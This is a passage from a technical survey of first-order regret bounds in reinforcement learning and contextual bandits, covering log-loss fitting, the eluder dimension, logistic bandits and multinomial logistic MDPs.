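The 2025 experiments by Ayoub and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the squared-loss solution exactly. They again used the inverted pendulum, with 45 datasets. Log loss led to fewer failures than squared loss with a small set of features. With a larger set, the two performed similarly, although log loss learned fastest. This fits the theory, which predicts that the choice of loss matters less as the class becomes more flexible. It also suggests that log loss's advantage could be small for large neural networks.

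Ayoub and colleagues call their results on two Atari games, Asterix and Seaquest, inconclusive. They chose these games because C51 had clearly beaten standard DQN, which uses squared loss, on both. On Seaquest, DQN with log loss matched C51 and beat the squared-loss version. On Asterix, the two versions of DQN performed about equally, and both did worse than C51. C51 differs from DQN with log loss in its bins and its distributional updates, so one or both of these may explain why C51 did better on Asterix.

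For contextual bandits, the two distributional papers tested their algorithms on three tasks based on real data: pricing houses, rating the risk of life-insurance customers, and classifying images from CIFAR-100. In the 2023 experiments, Wang and colleagues' algorithm, DistCB, combined FastCB's exploration rule with a likelihood fit. Over ten runs, it had a lower average cost than SquareCB and FastCB on every task. The first-order bounds for DistCB and FastCB don't explain DistCB's advantage, because they depend on A and L* in the same way.

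In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared DistUCB, an optimistic likelihood method, with RegCB, its squared-loss counterpart. The table gives average costs over three runs, with standard errors in brackets.

| Task | RegCB | DistUCB |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.708 (0.051) | 0.683 (0.057) |
| Insurance risk | 0.287 (0.058) | 0.248 (0.061) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.890 (0.053) | 0.862 (0.058) |

DistUCB did better on all three tasks, but each difference is smaller than the standard errors. The tasks are also a poor test of small-loss theory. In the housing task, where prices are scaled from 0 to 1, predicting too high a price gives a loss of 1, and any other prediction gives a loss of 1 minus the predicted price, so even a perfect prediction has a high loss for most cheap houses.

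### Can the optimistic versions run on a computer?

GOLF and O-DISCO have to find the most optimistic function among all those that remain plausible. This problem is NP-hard even in tabular MDPs, and changing the loss does not make it easier. The functions for different steps depend on each other through their targets, so the learner cannot optimise them one at a time. A contextual bandit has only one step, and DistUCB approximates the search with a neural network.

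A common substitute for optimism is to take a random action with a small probability ε. O-DISCO essentially becomes C51 if it uses this rule, stored past data and a discretised range of costs. But the regret bound for O-DISCO then no longer applies, and random actions explore poorly when only a long, specific sequence of actions leads to a good outcome.

FQI-LOG cannot explore, so it needs no optimism. Each update is an ordinary regression, which is convex with logistic models. But C must be finite for all policies, so the data must cover everything that any policy might do. P-DISCO, the batch version of O-DISCO, only needs data that cover the policy it is compared against. It assigns each policy the highest cost consistent with the data and picks the policy for which this cost is lowest, but this search is again NP-hard.

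Wang, Kallus and Sun propose a compromise in which the learner starts with a batch of data and also collects its own. Before each episode, it runs fitted Q-iteration with log loss on all the data so far and follows the resulting policy. If the batch has at least about T transitions per step, regret against any policy with expected cost v and coverage coefficient C is of order

H·√(v·T·(dₑ + C)·log N) + H²·(dₑ + C)·log N.

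| Method | Data | Completeness | Leading term scales with | Efficient with a regression oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOLF, squared loss | online | ordinary | √T | no |
| GOLF, log loss | online | ordinary | √L* | no |
| O-DISCO | online | distributional | √ΣVar | no |
| FQI-LOG | batch | ordinary | √(c*/n) | yes |
| P-DISCO | batch | distributional | √(Var/n) | no |
| Fitted Q-iteration, log loss | both | ordinary | √(v·T) | yes |

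With dₑ = C = 10, the hybrid method's leading term is only √2 times that of log-loss GOLF. But if the batch never includes an action that the optimal policy takes, C is infinite for that policy, and the theorem guarantees low regret only against policies that the batch covers.

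## Can the complexity of the model class cancel the gain?

The regret bounds for GOLF and O-DISCO depend on the eluder dimension dₑ of the model class. In the first-order versions, dₑ multiplies L* under the square root. If dₑ grows as fast as L* shrinks, the product stays the same and the first-order bound is no better than a worst-case one. Bakhtiari and colleagues argue that this happens with logistic models.

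### How the eluder dimension works

Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013. The version used with log loss starts from the excess loss ψ(x) of each candidate function, which is the amount by which its expected loss at input x exceeds that of the true function. Fix an error level ε. An input x is independent of the earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if some candidate has

ψ(x₁) + … + ψ(xₙ) ≤ ε, but ψ(x) > ε.

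Such a candidate fits the past well but is still wrong about x. The eluder dimension at level ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is independent of the ones before it, using the same level, ε or higher, for the whole sequence.

For example, let the inputs be numbers between 0 and 1 and the candidates be lines θ·x with θ between −1 and 1. If the true function is zero and the loss is squared error, then ψ(x) = θ²x². For ε = 0.01, the first input must have a square above 0.01, and the square of each later input must exceed the sum of the earlier squares. Eight inputs can satisfy this, with squares 0.0101, 0.0102, 0.0204, 0.0408, 0.0816, 0.1632, 0.3264 and 0.6528. A ninth square would have to exceed 1, so the dimension is 8.

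The eluder dimension of a linear class is roughly the number of parameters times a logarithm of 1/ε. Other classes can have a much larger dimension. For example, if there are 100 inputs and for each one some candidate is wrong only on that input, then all 100 are independent and the dimension is 100. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) gives bounds for both cases and shows that the dimension never exceeds the number of inputs.

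*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) links this version of the dimension to regret with a pigeonhole argument. Suppose the function the learner uses in each round has a total excess loss of at most β on past inputs, but in m rounds its excess loss at the new input is above ε. If the new input in one of these m rounds is not independent of some group of past inputs, the function must have an excess loss above ε on that group, so each of the m inputs can have at most β/ε disjoint groups of this kind before it. But one of them must have about m/dₑ such groups, so m is at most about dₑ·(β/ε + 1). Summing over all error levels bounds the total excess loss at new inputs by about dₑ·β, up to logarithms.

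### Where the logistic curve is flat

A generalised linear model computes a linear score ⟨a, θ⟩ from the feature vector a of an action and applies a fixed curve μ to it. In the logistic model, μ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). If a has length at most 1 and θ has length at most B, the score lies between −B and B. The constant κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the curve in this range, or any upper limit on that number. κ matters because the original bound on the eluder dimension of these models requires a slope bounded away from zero, as *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) recalls.

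An error in the score is harder to detect where the curve is flat. Predicting a score of 1 when the true score is 0 changes the predicted cost from 0.5 to 0.73 and raises the expected log loss by 0.12. Predicting −4 when the true score is −5 changes the predicted cost from 0.0067 to 0.018 and raises the expected log loss by 0.0047, about a twenty-fifth as much.

Suppose B = 5 and the best action has the lowest cost that the model allows, c* = 0.0067. Bakhtiari and colleagues use the upper bound κ = 3eᴮ ≈ 445, so c*·κ is about 3. If κ multiplies L* under the square root, the leading term is proportional to √(3T), and the small cost brings no benefit. The exact value of κ is about 150, which makes the product about 1, because the slope of the logistic curve, μ(1 − μ), is almost equal to μ when μ is small. Over a million rounds, √L* is about 82, but √(κ·L*) is at least 1,000.

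Their example is the low click-through rate of online adverts. Clicks are rewards, while their theorems are stated for costs, but the arithmetic is the same because the logistic curve is equally flat at both ends.

### How much does the lower bound prove?

Bakhtiari and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of a logistic class can grow exponentially with B. In their construction, the true score of every action is −B/2. For each action, a false parameter gives that action a score of 0, and so a predicted cost of 1/2, but gives all other actions scores close to −B/2. Trying one action therefore reveals little about the others. The directions that distinguish the actions need only be nearly perpendicular, and the number of such directions can grow exponentially with the dimension d, whereas fewer than d could be exactly perpendicular. The small overlaps between them add very little log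 loss because the logistic curve is flat near −B/2.

For the logistic model, their result is that the dimension is at least

(d − 1)/(4b) · exp(b/4300),

where b is the smaller of d − 1 and B rounded down. For B = 5, the exponential factor is at most 1.001. The general theorem has a sharper formula, but even that exceeds d only when B is above about 245, where the costs in the construction are around 10⁻⁵³. The result therefore describes how the dimension grows in the limit and has no force at practical values of B.

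It also does not prove that the gain disappears completely. For large B and d, the exponent in the sharper formula approaches B/40, while the costs in the construction shrink as e^(−B/2), so the product of the formula's value and the costs still goes to zero. The known upper bounds on the dimension do contain κ, so the cancellation affects the regret bounds derived from them. A better estimate of the dimension might recover part of the gain.

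### Counting only small errors

The remedy is to localise the eluder dimension by considering only error levels up to some limit σ. The long sequences in the lower bound for the logistic model use an error level of 1/8 and cannot occur at much lower levels.

The localised dimension of the logistic class is of order d·log(1 + B²/ε), without κ, because the class behaves almost like a linear one when scores are close to the true scores. Suppose a false parameter has excess loss above a small level ω at a new action. We can move it in a straight line towards the true parameter until its excess loss at that action is exactly ω. Log loss is convex in the parameter, so this cannot increase the errors on earlier actions, and the moved parameter still shows that the new action is independent. The excess loss at any action is at least the squared error in the score divided by 2κ, so if ω is at most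 1/(4κ), the moved parameter's scores are within 1 of the true scores on all the actions so far. Over this distance, the slope of the logistic curve changes by at most a factor of e.

Bakhtiari and colleagues use this to analyze ℓ-UCB, a bandit counterpart of GOLF, where ℓ is the loss function. The algorithm keeps every function whose total loss on past data is within β of the best fit, then picks the function and action with the lowest predicted cost. As with FastCB, the analysis works with log loss but not with squared loss.

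The analysis divides the rounds into two groups. In some rounds, the chosen function has an excess loss of at most σ at the action played, and the usual first-order argument applies with the localised dimension. The proof charges the maximum regret of 1 for every other round and uses the pigeonhole argument to limit their number. With high probability,

regret ≤ 3·√(L*·Γ) + 6Γ + (4β/σ + 1)·d_σ + 1,

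where d_σ is the localised dimension at level σ, and Γ is about β times the localised dimension at level 1/T, up to constants and logarithms. Setting σ = 1/(4κ) puts κ into the additive term and keeps it out of the leading one. The algorithm itself does not use σ.

For the logistic model, the bound is of order

d·√(B·L*) + d²·B²·eᴮ,

up to logarithms. The exponential factor has moved, but it has not gone away. With d = 10 and B = 5, the additive term is about 370,000 without constants. If the best cost is again 0.0067, the bound drops below the worst-case rate d·√(B·T) only after about 330 million rounds. For B = 10 and the corresponding best cost, this takes about 5 × 10¹³ rounds. The explicit constants make matters worse: for B = 5, a million rounds and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the theorem allows for more than a billion rounds with large errors.

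This form of the theorem corrects the version published in 2025, which restricted the class of functions instead of the error level. That version's additive term counted the rounds in which the chosen function lay outside a neighbourhood of the truth, and a function had to be accurate for every action to be in the neighbourhood. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) points out that this count can grow linearly with T, because a learner may never get accurate scores for actions it does not play. The original proof had bounded only the errors at the actions played, which is all the corrected definition needs, so the objection no longer applies. Bakhtiari and colleagues credit Abeille with finding the mistake.

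### Comparison with specialised logistic bandits

Early bounds for logistic bandits, such as Filippi and colleagues' in 2010, grew as κ·√T. From 2020, Faury, Abeille and others moved κ out of the leading term, and in 2021 Abeille and colleagues proved a lower bound of order d·√(T·c*·(1 − c*)). The 2022 algorithm of Faury and colleagues matches that lower bound up to a factor of B and logarithms. ℓ-UCB also comes close, but its bound is small only when costs are near 0, not when they are near 1. The additive term of the 2022 bound, B⁶·d·κ, grows more slowly with d than ℓ-UCB's, but for d = 10 and B = 5 it is about 23.5 million, compared with 370,000 for ℓ-UCB.

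Logistic bandit algorithms usually assume that each cost is 0 or 1, while ℓ-UCB allows any costs between 0 and 1 whose means follow the model. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because a learner that observes a cost of 0.3 can flip a coin that comes up 1 with probability 0.3 and pass the result to an algorithm that assumes costs of 0 or 1. The mean stays the same, so a first-order bound carries over. Bakhtiari and colleagues call this Bernoullisation and note that it destroys any second-order advantage. For example, if an action always costs exactly 0.5, fitting the original costs with log loss gives the correct mean after one observation, while the typical error after 10,000 coin flips is still 0.005.

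Finding the most optimistic function in ℓ-UCB's confidence set is hard in general. For logistic models, Bakhtiari and colleagues enclose the set in an ellipsoid, which reduces the search to adding an exploration bonus to each action's score. This bonus is larger than the original set requires by a factor that grows with B.

Other recent results remove κ from the leading term but don't make that term small when L* is small. *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026) gives a bound with a leading term of order √(d·T) for a finite number of actions, and κ appears only in an additive term and inside logarithms. Ben Yahmed and colleagues study a learner that picks two options and observes only which one a user prefers. Their definition of the eluder dimension multiplies the squared error in the score by the slope of the curve at the true score. For linear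 rewards, their bound is of order d·√T + κ·d³. They call it first-order because the leading term depends on the slope at the optimum. But at the optimum the learner compares the best option with itself, so the slope is always 1/4 and the leading term grows with √T on every instance.

### From bandits to reinforcement learning

The 2022 algorithm of Faury and colleagues localises through a warm-up phase, in which it plays a well-chosen set of actions until all the remaining parameters are close to the true one. They also propose a version that rejects some data instead of warming up. A bandit learner can run the warm-up because every action is available in every round. In reinforcement learning, the learner cannot place itself in an informative state. It first has to find a policy that reaches the state, which requires knowing the transitions. Bakhtiari and colleagues therefore stress that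 their localisation takes place only in the proof.

Their algorithm for reinforcement learning, ℓ-GOLF, is GOLF with a general loss. With log loss it is essentially the algorithm that Wang, Kallus and Sun had already analysed, and it too requires ordinary Bellman completeness. The change is in the analysis. An input is now the distribution of states and actions that a policy produces at one step of the episode, and a function's error is its average excess loss over that distribution. The proof sets aside every episode in which this error exceeds σ at some step and charges it the maximum regret of 1. If the total cost of an episode is at most 1, regret is at most

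5·√(H·L*·Γ) + 12·H·Γ + (4β/σ + 1)·d_σ + H,

where d_σ and the dimension in Γ are now sums over the H steps. The leading term has the same form as before, with the localised dimension in place of the global one.

Bakhtiari and colleagues describe this as the first genuine first-order bound for episodic reinforcement learning with bounded total costs. That description holds only if the localised dimension is small, and they do not calculate the dimension for any reinforcement learning model. Their calculation for logistic bandits does not carry over directly, because it compares every candidate with one true parameter and weights each observation according to the slope at its true score. ℓ-GOLF compares each candidate with its own Bellman update, so the slopes differ between candidates.

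The earlier theorems for O-DISCO and log-loss GOLF remain correct, but how useful they are depends on the model class. In tabular and low-rank MDPs, the number of state-action pairs or features limits the global dimension regardless of the costs, so the improvement from √T to √L* is real. The improvement is in doubt for classes that pass a score through a sigmoid. FQI-LOG used such a class in the mountain-car experiments, but its batch bound does not involve the eluder dimension. Localisation does not make GOLF's search for an optimistic function easier.

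### Logistic transitions

The logistic curve can describe the transitions instead of the costs. In a multinomial logistic MDP, the probability of moving to state s′ is proportional to exp(⟨φ(s′ | s, a), θ⟩), where the features φ are known and the vector θ has norm at most B and may differ between steps. The first regret bound for this model, from 2023, was of order κ·d·H²·√T, and a 2024 algorithm removed κ from the leading term.

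*Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs* (Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi, 2026) reduces the leading term further, to B·d·H²·σ̄·√T. Here σ̄² is the variance of the next state's optimal value, averaged over the states the learner visits and divided by H². It is small if the optimal action has a nearly certain outcome, or if all likely next states are about equally good.

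The leading term alone implies a first-order rate for rewards. The variance of the next state's value is at most H times its mean, and under any policy the expected optimal value of the states visited is at most V*. On average σ̄² is therefore at most V*/H, and the leading term is at most of order B·d·√(H³·V*·T). However, the theorem also contains a term of order √(H³·T), which does not shrink with the variance or with V*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for B = 1 and d = 10 this term is larger when V* is below 0.01. It comes from a worst-case inequality for the random transitions, so a variance-based inequality might remove it.

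Boudart and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches the leading term. In their hard instance, σ̄ is of order 1/√H, so this bound does not establish the best rate for smaller variances.

Unlike ℓ-GOLF, their algorithm begins with an exploration phase, which lasts on the order of κ⁸·d⁶ episodes, where κ now limits how small the transition probabilities can be. Even with two possible next states, B = 1 and d = 10, κ can be 9.5 or more, and κ⁸·d⁶ is then at least about 7 × 10¹³. The phase adds imaginary transitions to the data, with next states that the algorithm itself selects, and does not steer the learner to informative states. The imaginary transitions cannot provide information about the true θ. If the states that the learner actually visits also provide no information about some component of θ, the estimate of that component will be the same whatever its true value is. The lemma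 that guarantees accurate estimates after this phase therefore appears to need a further assumption about which states the learner reaches. Boudart and colleagues report that the phase seems unnecessary in their experiments, and they leave an algorithm without it to future work.

In the later phase, the learner maximises the predicted value over all plausible parameters, instead of adding a bonus, to keep the dependence on the variance. This is computationally difficult because the problem is not concave. The method used in the experiments finds only a local maximum, for which the proof of optimism does not hold.
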